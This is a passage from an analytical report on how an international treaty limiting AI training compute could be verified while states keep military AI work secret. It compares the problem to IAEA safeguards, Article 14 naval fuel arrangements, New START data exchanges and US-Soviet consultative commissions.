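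A limit in FLOP also weakens with time, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues relied on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing required falls to about a third each year. That estimate covered only the main phase of training, for models from 2012 to 2023. One month after the draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and found that the requirement had been falling by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year. This figure comes from a line drawn through the models that needed the least computing for their level of ability at the time.

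The difference matters a great deal for a treaty. If a dangerous ability requires $C$ FLOP when the agreement starts, and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it will drop to a limit of $T$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln r} \text{ years.}$$

Suppose the ability requires $10^{25}$ FLOP at the start, ten times the limit in the draft's ban. The table shows how long the ban would keep the ability out of reach, and when a year of computing on 16 unmonitored H100s, about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, would be enough to produce it.

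| Yearly fall in computing required | Possible under the $10^{24}$ limit after | Possible in a year on 16 H100s after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 17 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 11 months |

None of these rates is well established. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The cost of using models is also falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that software improvements cut the price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test by a factor of about 3.2 each year, with a plausible range of 1.5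 to 6.8. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips can therefore do more each year even if its owner never trains a model.

There is also evidence that a treaty would slow this erosion. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many efficiency gains appear mainly in very large training runs, and small developers have benefited much less from them. If so, a cap on training would slow the progress that weakens it, and rates measured without a cap would overstate how fast it erodes. Nobody has tested this under a cap.

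Scher and colleagues anticipated the problem and offer several remedies. They set the ban's threshold low to leave a margin. Their draft would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, and limit monitored training runs to approved techniques. If the limits still proved too loose, the director-general could lower them immediately for 30 days. The United States and China would then both have to agree to keep the change. Another version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would leave lasting changes to a majority vote in a council of 15 states.

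By August 2026 Barnett was giving the full range of 3 to 60 times a year and saying that the limits would have to fall as training became more efficient. If progress continued unchecked, a dangerous model might eventually need only one consumer graphics chip, at which point limits on computing would stop working. Long before that, smaller hidden sites would become dangerous, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for such sites to fail before the rest of the system does.

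The research ban is especially weak against classified programs. Barnett acknowledges that a state which keeps inspectors out of its military data centers may keep them out of its secret research too. State A's scientists could discover a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of ten, test it in runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP and tell nobody. The treaty's limits, which other experts had based on published methods, would then be ten times too high for State A. Barnett's partial answer is that few people can do such research at the highest level, so other governments might notice if a secret program recruited them. Watching for recruitment would help much less if AI systems did the research.

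A related weakness is that the draft lets states run old models freely, on the judgment that the AI systems of August 2025 could do little to advance superintelligence. That judgment is now more than a year old. Barnett writes that once a model can automate AI research, a treaty will have to monitor its use as well as the training of new models. Monitors would then have to look at what State A's classified chips were working on, which a limit on training was supposed to make unnecessary.

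### What a threshold gives away

Proving compliance with a limit reveals something about a secret program, even when the limit applies whatever the use. If State A proves that it has kept to $10^{24}$ FLOP, its rival learns an upper bound on the compute used to train each of State A's models since the agreement began. The limit is meant to provide this assurance, but it also means State A can no longer benefit from letting the rival suspect that it has trained a larger model.

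A more exact figure reveals more. If State A reports a secret training run of $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the rival's experts can look up what public models of that size can do and make a rough guess at the secret one's general ability. They won't know its specialty, though the date of the report may help them guess, for instance if it comes shortly after State A buys a new radar system. The register of chip connections offers another clue, because training large models requires much faster links between chips than running them does. Six sites with slow links are probably for running models, while a site with very fast links was probably built for training.

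A treaty could limit some of this by asking only which range a run falls into, but the MIRI draft requires an estimate of the run's total FLOP. State A would find it harder to hide what it wants during the negotiations. If its diplomats accept a ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP for everything except post-training, where they insist on $10^{25}$, the other side will reasonably suspect that State A has a large secret model and plans to keep improving it.

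## Military exclusions in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked alongside secret military programs for decades. Its safeguards use accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Much military work stays outside the system. The five nuclear-weapon states decide which of their plants inspectors may visit, and the United States has written a broad security exclusion into its agreements. The other members may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine.

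### Voluntary offers by the nuclear-weapon states

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections. During the treaty negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this. They feared that inspections would slow their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while their American and British competitors faced neither problem. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance", and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department history *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy* credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries. The other three nuclear-weapon states later made offers too.

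Under the American agreement, which took effect in December 1980, the United States alone decides which facilities to list as eligible for inspection, and the IAEA alone decides which of those to inspect. The United States can remove a facility from the list at any time. It must normally give advance notice if the IAEA has selected that facility, stating the date and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material there, according to Article 34 in the text posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. It can skip the advance notice in "exceptional circumstances." The United States can also move material from an inspected plant to an unlisted one without giving a reason, as long as it notifies the agency first. The inspectors check only that no material leaves an inspected plant in any other way.

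The IAEA inspects few of the listed facilities. The United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting them all would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed that inspectors concentrate on plants with advanced designs or strong foreign competitors, and the agency adopted the idea. In 1981 it picked two power reactors and one fuel factory from an American list of more than 200 facilities, and until 1988 it switched to different ones about every two years.

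The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, has put more than 250 of them on the list. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* counts twelve that the IAEA has inspected since 1980. Another NRC account gives thirteen, all between 1980 and 2005: six reactors, five fuel factories and two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. Either count is about 5% of the plants listed. These figures omit government sites run by the Department of Energy, where the offer has also brought some military material under inspection. After President Bill Clinton promised in 1993 to open surplus weapons material to the IAEA, the United States placed highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford under safeguards.

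The other four nuclear-weapon states accept little more. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, lists the facilities that the IAEA named in its annual report for 2019: three each in China, France and Britain, and one each in Russia and the United States. The agency does not publish how many inspections it makes in these countries. Its yearly conclusion for 2024 covered only nuclear material in the selected facilities, not the rest of each country.

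If State A copied this arrangement, it would list its 34 open sites, and at the American rate inspectors would visit about two of them. They would learn nothing about the 60,000 H100-equivalents at the six classified sites, and State A could remove an open site from the list whenever it wanted to do secret work there. This gap was tolerable under the NPT because the five nuclear-weapon states were already allowed nuclear weapons, and their offers to accept inspections were meant to reassure foreign competitors rather than to prevent weapons work. An AI treaty would be meant to limit the governments that run the secret programs, so this exclusion would defeat much of its purpose.

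### The American security exclusion

In the 1990s the IAEA drew up a Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states give the agency more information and let inspectors visit more places at short notice, including some with no nuclear material. The United States signed its version in 1998. According to the NRC's *Additional Protocol*, this version is nearly identical to the model except for one article, which exempts places and activities of direct national security significance. Under the U.S. Code, the United States will not allow inspections of these places, activities and information, or declare anything about them.

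The protocol also provides for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host might cover a control panel or keep inspectors to a set route. Under the model protocol, a state can't use managed access to block the checks inspectors need to rule out undeclared nuclear work. The United States has kept more control by reserving the right to decide when and where managed access applies, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021).

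The Pentagon's internal rules show how broadly such an exclusion can apply. An instruction from the DoD (2019), as the Department of War was then called, requires officials to use managed access as much as possible during a visit, but only to keep inspectors away from sensitive defense work. If that is not enough, officials must invoke the exclusion and refuse entry. The exclusion covers current and former military sites, and it can cover a civilian facility just because it is close to one. If a military office lacks the information to decide whether a facility is sensitive, it must exclude the facility until it has that information. For the protocol, the rules also cover military programs that the department funds, wherever they take place.

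Congress also restricted wide-area environmental sampling to protect secrets. Inspectors can detect hidden nuclear work by testing air, water and soil over a wide area for traces of uranium or plutonium. Under the law, as reproduced on GovInfo, the president must first determine that such sampling would not give the IAEA access to anything of direct national security significance.

Under the same rules, State A could exclude an open data center because it stands next to an army base. It could also exclude part of a commercial site because an AI company trains a model there under a military contract. Many AI firms now supply the Pentagon, so excluding sites because they receive military funding would exempt much of the civilian industry. A treaty could limit exclusions to a fixed number of sites or chips. State A would then have to give up one exclusion to claim another once it reached the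 limit.

### Taking uranium out of safeguards

States without nuclear weapons have fewer freedoms, because their safeguards agreements cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, wherever it is. These agreements follow a standard text, called INFCIRC/153 after its IAEA document number. But the NPT forbids these states only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, so it does not stop them from using uranium for other military purposes, such as powering a warship. Paragraph 14 of the standard text, usually called Article 14 in individual agreements, sets out how a state can remove uranium from safeguards for such a use.

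The state first tells the IAEA about the activity. According to the text that FAS reproduces, it must then give two assurances. One is that the military use does not conflict with any earlier promise to keep that material in peaceful use, such as a promise to the country that supplied it. The other is that the state will not use the material to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while safeguards are not applied.

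The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material and of any exports of it. Composition matters because uranium enriched to 90% or more can be used in a bomb, while the fuel in most power stations cannot. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity.

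The IAEA's agreement covers timing, procedure and reporting. It does not involve approving the military activity or receiving "classified knowledge" of it. A navy can therefore keep its reactor design and its submarines' movements secret. The IAEA knows how much uranium has been removed from its accounts, and has the state's assurance that none of it is in a nuclear weapon.

The paragraph sets no limit on how much material can be outside safeguards or for how long. Safeguards lapse only while the material is in the military activity, but the text doesn't define when that activity starts. A narrow reading is that it starts when fuel goes into a submarine's reactor, but a broad reading could include making and storing the fuel, when the uranium is much easier to steal or divert. The paragraph also doesn't specify whether the IAEA's staff can conclude an arrangement alone or need the consent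 of its 35-country Board of Governors.

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No state has yet completed an arrangement under paragraph 14, but Australia may be the first. In 2021 it formed the AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States, and it now plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered ones. Their reactors would use weapon-grade uranium. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the program, and its partners intend to supply the reactors as sealed units.

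China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda. *INFCIRC/1293*, a 2025 IAEA circular that records critics' views rather than the agency's own, sets out the main objections. The critics object that nuclear-weapon states would transfer large amounts of weapon-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, where it would be outside safeguards. They consider this so different from peaceful nuclear trade that treating the two alike would damage the safeguards system. China also wants governments to discuss the matter among themselves, rather than leave it to Australia and the agency.

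The AUKUS governments answer that the NPT's drafters foresaw nuclear-powered ships and that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment, as long as the uranium is not for weapons and safeguards obligations are met. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) argued that China's proposed discussions would undermine every state's right to deal with the IAEA directly and in confidence. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) repeated the point and rejected as "categorically false" the suggestion that anyone would bypass the Board. Once Australia and the agency's staff have agreed on an arrangement, it will go to the Board for "appropriate action", a phrase that does not settle whether the Board must approve the arrangement or can simply take note of it.

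The AUKUS governments have the stronger legal case, because paragraph 14 allows some military uses and does not limit enrichment. China's complaint about the size of the gap is harder to answer. Australia and its partners have offered assurances that would make their arrangement safer, such as the promise not to reprocess fuel, but paragraph 14 would not require the same assurances from the next country to use it.

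The talks have moved slowly. According to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026), Australia and the IAEA held another round in Australia in March 2026, and in June they were still discussing how to define the sites and the "material balance area", a zone in which the agency tracks all nuclear material going in and out. Inspectors had already visited places connected with the program and taken environmental samples. The AUKUS governments say that the final arrangement will let the IAEA confirm, throughout the submarines' lives, that no declared material has been diverted and that Australia has no undeclared nuclear activities. If it does, Australia will have accepted much more checking than paragraph 14 requires.

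Brazil's plan is older than Australia's and relies on domestic uranium enrichment, so Brazil cannot promise to forgo enrichment as Australia has. Brazil has a joint safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' shared inspection agency. That agreement requires "special procedures" for naval fuel instead of allowing a period without safeguards, which gives inspectors a better basis for asking to keep some checks. Australia's statement to the IAEA Board on the Brazilian program, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Biggs, 2024), welcomed the continuing cooperation on those procedures. The Board considered naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea as three separate items on 18 November 2026, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026).

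South Korea's appearance on that list bears out a concern that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, raised in October 2021, when he said AUKUS could set a precedent for other countries, according to PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021). In September 2026 Grossi told the Board that South Korea had formally asked to start consultations on an Article 14 arrangement. South Korea hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November, in his first report on the plan, Grossi said the agency was satisfied with South Korea's cooperation so far. A foreign ministry official quoted in 이's *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?* (2026) expects technical talks to continue in 2027 and wants the arrangement to protect military secrets.

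### Withdrawing State A's classified chips

An AI treaty could use the same procedure. All of State A's 400,000 H100-equivalents would start under monitoring, and State A could withdraw 60,000 of them for military work that the treaty permits. The table shows a one-year withdrawal.

| Step | What State A tells the treaty's inspectors | What it can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It will withdraw 60,000 H100-equivalents on 1 March | Which service wants them |
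| Assurances | It will train no model above the treaty's limit, and the withdrawal breaks no promise to a chip supplier | What it will train or run |
| Arrangement | The chips will be out for 12 months; it gives their types and memory, and reports any change in the total | Where the chips are |
| Return | The chips are back at monitored sites, ready for counting | What they did while they were away |

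State A would reveal that it has secret AI work and how much computing power that work uses, but not what the work is or where it happens. This is better for the rival than a simple exemption, which would let State A expand beyond the 60,000 chips without announcing it. The rival would still need a way to find chips that State A had never declared.

The quantity and the period also limit how much computing State A can do with the withdrawn chips. At the daily rate worked out earlier, the limit is about $7.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP over a year. If the treaty capped a training run at $10^{27}$ FLOP, State A could not exceed the cap in that year even by using every withdrawn chip on one model, so the rival would not need to know what the chips were doing. If the cap were $10^{26}$ FLOP, the same withdrawal would be enough for seven forbidden runs. To make a breach impossible, State A would have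 to return all the chips within 48 days or withdraw only about 7,900 of them for the year.

Negotiators would need a wide margin, because the calculation depends on how efficiently State A uses its chips. Under Scher and colleagues' more generous assumptions, the same chips could perform $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in a year, nearly twice the higher limit. State A could also save a half-trained model, return the chips on time and finish the run during its next withdrawal. The treaty would therefore have to add up the computation from successive withdrawals.

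### Why counting chips on return proves less

The comparison with submarine fuel fails when the chips are returned. A bomb contains uranium or plutonium, so a state that makes one from withdrawn fuel has less material to return. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, and a shortfall of that size would need an explanation. The count isn't perfect, because a reactor burns some of its uranium, and the amount depends on how hard the submarine has worked, which a navy may want to hide. Still, missing material is evidence that something may be wrong.

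Training a model uses up electricity and time but no chips. State A could withdraw 60,000 H100-equivalents, train a forbidden model and return all 60,000 in working order. The inspectors' count would be correct but would not reveal the violation. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. Inspectors who counted centrifuges after a year's absence would not know how much uranium had passed through them.

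State A could keep the model at the secret site after returning the machines, and no known method could prove that it had deleted every copy. A treaty could require State A to wipe the returned machines and declare any model it moved from a secret site to a monitored one. These rules would stop State A from quietly passing a forbidden model to its civilian companies, but the intelligence service could keep a copy and run it on the next chips that State A withdrew.

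Uranium also needs further work before it becomes a weapon. Spent submarine fuel has to go through a chemical plant, and inspectors can look for one elsewhere in the country even while the fuel is off limits. A trained model needs only computing power to run, which the state already has from the withdrawal.

Naval reactor fuel can also stay in use much longer than AI chips. Some naval reactors run for more than 30 years without refueling, so the IAEA may wait decades to inspect the uranium again. An AI chip may be obsolete within five or six years, and State A might prefer to destroy its secret chips rather than return them. Inspectors would then need to watch the destruction or examine the remains. Otherwise, State A could report chips as scrapped while still using them.

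A short withdrawal limits how much unmonitored computing State A can do, and frequent counts make it harder to divert chips permanently. But neither measure can show afterwards what the chips produced. The rival would have to plan for the worst case, a single secret model trained with the full $7.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, even if State A had used the chips only for weather forecasting all year.

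## Detailed exchange between two states with only totals made public

The United States and Russia avoided much of this guesswork about their long-range nuclear weapons under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from December 1994 to December 2009, and its successor, New START. Twice a year, each government gave the other a detailed account of its missiles and bombers and the bases that housed them, while the public saw much less. A similar deal might suit State A if it is willing to tell its rival, but not the rest of the world, about its six classified sites.

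### What the two governments told each other

The New START exchange began before the treaty was in force. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the two governments had to swap diagrams of their sites within 45 days of signing. Within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, each had to give the other a full database that listed missiles, launchers and bombers by base, with the coordinates of each facility. Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, much like a serial number, which inspectors could check against the records.

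Each side updated its data every six months, with figures as of 1 March and 1 September. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists the warhead figures each update had to include: the overall total, separate totals for land-based and submarine-based missiles, and the number at each missile or submarine base.

Notifications covered changes between updates. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for repairs, the owner had five days to report the change. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow the missile by satellite. Most notifications went through special government centers in Washington and Moscow. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

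Both treaties also covered telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, such as its acceleration. START required each side to share recordings of almost every test flight and banned most encryption, because telemetry helped the other side work out what a type of missile could carry. Telemetry mattered less under New START, since inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. Each year the two sides were to agree on an equal number of launches, up to five, and exchange recordings of them.

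New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at other places such as storage and repair sites. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts declared the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. The hosts could cover them but had to give each one its own cover, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Inspectors could therefore count warheads without seeing their design.

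Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If a share $f$ of the missiles carry more warheads than the owner has declared, and the inspectors choose at random, their chance of finding at least one such missile in a year is

$$1-(1-f)^{10}.$$

The chance that a year's inspections would catch an overloaded missile is 40% if one missile in 20 is overloaded, and 89% if one in five is. A state could probably hide a few extra warheads for a year, but not a large increase. The State Department acknowledges that even full data and inspections would have left some doubt about Russia's exact number. The declarations still made each inspection more useful, because the hosts had to declare a warhead count for every missile at the base before they knew which one the inspectors would pick.

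### Who could publish what

In 1994, the two sides and START's other parties (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) agreed on a long list of rules for publication. The list is Annex 1 to the treaty's Notification Protocol, and the U.S. State Department reproduces it in *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). It sorts 153 kinds of notification into three groups.

| Rule for publication | Kinds of notification | Examples |
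|---|---|---|
| Never | 24 | Identifiers of mobile missiles; accidental loss of a weapon; requests to display bombers in the open |
| After three months | 100 | The six-monthly data; new facilities; destruction of missile silos |
| After three months, unless the state that provided the information objects | 29 | Movements of mobile launchers; major bomber exercises; transfers of weapons to or from another country |

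The three-month delay began when the activity ended, so a mobile launcher would be back at its base long before the public could read about its journey. The launcher's owner could still block publication indefinitely. Names, passport numbers and geographic coordinates stayed secret in every group of notifications. Under a separate annex, the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, only the state that had supplied telemetry could publish it, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

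New START replaced the list with three paragraphs in Article VII, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces. Paragraph 5 let each government publish data on its own weapons, but a government could publish the other side's data only if that side agreed in the treaty's joint commission. Paragraph 6 barred each government from releasing coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams, even for its own sites, unless both sides agreed.

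Paragraph 7 allowed three totals for each side to be made public: deployed missiles and bombers, which the treaty limited to 700; the warheads that the treaty counted for them, limited to 1,550; and launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, limited to 800. Anyone could compare the published totals with these limits, but only the two governments had the details needed to check the totals.

Under START, most of what Russia reported could become public after three months. New START reversed that default, keeping everything except Russia's three totals secret unless Russia agreed to release it.

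In *New START Data Exchange* (2011), the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen warned that the public might learn less under New START than it had under START. Under START, the two governments had published totals twice a year, and the United States had also released, on request, the much longer underlying document, which gave figures for each weapon type and facility in both countries. After the first New START exchange, an American official told Kristensen that all the exchanges were classified and that even general numbers might not be released. Kristensen argued that the two governments should at least publish a breakdown by weapon type and should keep releasing the full unclassified data. He feared that less openness would make it harder to bring other nuclear-armed states into arms control.

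He was right about the Russian data but too pessimistic about the American data. In June 2011 the State Department published the first totals, which showed 1,800 American and 1,537 Russian warheads, and it continued to publish both sides' totals twice a year. It also released an unclassified version of its own detailed data on request, and Kristensen usually posted it online. The public no longer got base-by-base figures for Russia, but the US government still did, so the new secrecy did not weaken its ability to check the treaty. Researchers and other governments had to rely more on their own estimates.

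### Suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026

The exchange broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally barred inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western flight bans and visa rules kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. It still sent its data that September, reporting 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

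On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing Western hostility over Ukraine and the need to take account of British and French nuclear weapons. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to respect the three limits.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own March update in response. On 15 May it voluntarily published its three totals as of 1 March: 662 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,419 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. These figures were a small part of what it would normally have sent, and Russia now received only what was public. From 1 June the United States also stopped sending treaty notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld telemetry.

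In *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension*, Teasdale (2023) argued that the U.S. release in May kept the Kremlin from blaming both sides equally for the decline of arms control. The release did not persuade Russia to publish its own totals.

Without the exchange, American officials could still rule out a large violation but not a small one. They had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits by a large amount in 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports that a year later they judged that Russia had "likely exceeded" the limits by the end of 2025, and again ruled out a large breach. Russia could easily have gone slightly over the limit from 1,549 warheads. In its report on 2024, the State Department did not find that Russia's noncompliance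 threatened American security.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections or data exchanges. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day the American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that data exchanges and inspections had been useful, but he objected that the treaty omitted thousands of shorter-range Russian weapons and all of China's weapons.

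Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw denied that there was any informal agreement to do so, RFE/RL reported.

Two older agreements still provide for some exchange. A 1988 agreement requires each side to notify the other before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and a 1989 agreement requires notice of major exercises by strategic forces. The United States kept sending these notices when it stopped sending others in 2023. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, confirmed that Russia remained committed to both agreements, according to Interfax's *Vacuum in arms control will appear from Feb 2026*. The Kremlin said it had notified the United States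 before testing its Sarmat missile on 12 May 2026, according to Space War. These notices reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but they don't reveal how many weapons the other has.

Little has replaced the rest. The day New START expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces, the Associated Press (2026) reported. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The State Department had published a version of its compliance report each year, but the public may lose that source too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* urges Congress to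 require new reports to fill the gap.

### State A's three tiers

Suppose State A and its rival agree to cap their total computing capacity and copy these rules. The table shows who would learn what.

| Tier | What State A provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| The rival only | Coordinates and diagrams of all 40 sites, the capacity of each classified site, and chip serial numbers | At the start, with updates every six months |
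| The rival first, the public later | Notice of chips added, moved or scrapped, and of new sites | To the rival within five days; to the public after three months, unless State A objects |
| Everyone | Total installed capacity (400,000 H100-equivalents) and total capacity in storage | Every six months |

State A would probably publish the notices from its 34 open sites and withhold those from the six classified ones. The storage total serves the same purpose as New START's limit on non-deployed launchers, which made it harder for either side to build up a reserve and deploy it suddenly. Outsiders could still work out the classified share by subtraction, but not where those chips were or how many sites held them.

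The rival would learn that the secret program exists, where it is and how large it is, but not what it does. State A would also have to decide whether to share logs of its training runs, the nearest equivalent to telemetry. These logs record a run's size and progress, and could reveal much more about the work than a chip count does. The two states could follow New START and exchange logs from a small, equal number of runs each year, with each free to withhold logs from its most sensitive runs.

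New START's deadlines might be too slow for computing. If a state takes five days to report that a missile has gone to a workshop, the other side loses very little. In the same five days, 60,000 H100-equivalents could perform about $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the training limit in the MIRI draft. If the treaty's limit were $10^{26}$ FLOP, a five-day delay would be tolerable, but six-monthly updates alone would not be enough, because the secret chips could perform almost four times that much computation between updates.

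### What made the exchange tolerable

Russia and the United States could accept so much disclosure partly because each could already observe most of what the database contained by satellite. Missile silos, submarine ports and bomber bases are hard to hide, and New START banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or using concealment to obstruct verification, apart from normal cover at missile bases. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, judges that satellites and similar means can probably confirm compliance with the limits of 700 and 800, but that the warhead limit is harder to check without notifications and inspections. The number of warheads on the missiles was therefore the most valuable new information in the exchange.

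The database also left part of each force hard to attack. It listed the home bases of submarines and mobile launchers, but New START did not limit where they could patrol or require either state to report their positions on patrol. An enemy with a complete copy would still not know where to find them on patrol. Fixed silos lacked this protection, but each side had known where the other's silos were for decades.

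A data center cannot be moved, so its coordinates stay useful to an attacker for as long as the building is in use. Russia raised a similar worry in Geneva in February 2026, when its delegate complained that Ukraine, with help from Western intelligence, had struck strategic facilities declared under New START, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The delegate did not allege that anyone had used the treaty's data for targeting. State A's generals would still ask what a rival might do in a war with the coordinates of six secret data centers.

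The rival would also learn less from satellites about computing than about missiles. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. A classified site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 14 megawatts, which a factory or a large military base might also use. The rival could easily overlook such a site, or find the building and not know whether it held AI chips or ordinary servers. State A could also replace old chips with newer ones and perhaps double the site's capacity without a larger building or power line.

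Satellites also struggle to detect extra warheads on existing missiles, but the possible error there is smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed arsenals by fully loading every missile and bomber. Doing that across the American land-based force would take a lot of time, staff and money. Computing capacity can grow much faster. If State A doubled its secret capacity every year and the exchange stopped for three years, as the US-Russian exchange did between Russia's suspension and the treaty's expiry, the rival's figure of 60,000 would be too low by a factor of eight.

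An exchange would tell the rival little new about State A's large commercial sites, because company announcements, power contracts and satellite images already reveal much of the information. Declaring the classified sites is riskier, and the risk depends on what the rival already knows. If it has found four of the six, State A gives up little by declaring those four. But the first exchange would also give the rival the coordinates of the other two, which it could keep even if it suspended the treaty a year later.

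## Verification channels open to two states only

State A's rival would eventually see something that did not fit the data it had received, such as a new power line at a classified site whose declared capacity had not changed. The rival would want an explanation, and State A would want to give it to the rival alone. The United States and the Soviet Union set up private commissions to handle such questions without an international agency.

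### Three commissions

The first such channel was the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in December 1972. It dealt with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against long-range missiles, and SALT I, the first limits on the missiles themselves. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reproduces the commission's rules. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. They met at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

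The meetings were private, and the commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that this privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, pointed out that the rule did not let the Soviet side veto what the US government released. The executive branch told several congressional committees about any understandings the commission reached, but the minutes of a June 1974 meeting, *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), stayed secret for almost thirty years.

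The commissioners also settled technical rules that the treaties had left open. In 1974 they completed procedures for dismantling missile launchers, on the principle that reactivating an old launcher should take much longer than building a new one.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, had a Special Verification Commission that either side could call to meet. The governments signed the commission's operating rules in December 1988, after more than 200 inspections had taken place. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the commission's work when the Soviet Union broke up, and that the five states later signed seven agreements drafted there.

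New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had a clearer power to change details. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, it could amend the treaty's protocol, which contained the inspection and notification rules, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Anything more needed a formal amendment. If one side deployed a new long-range weapon and claimed the treaty did not cover it, that side had to try to settle the matter in the commission, but the commission could not stop the deployment in the meantime.

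An AI treaty would need frequent technical changes, because new chips appear every year. A commission could decide how many H100-equivalents each new chip counts for. But under a cap on total capacity, that number determines how many chips a state may own, so the state disadvantaged by the decision could argue that the change is substantive and needs ratification.

### Two disputed radars

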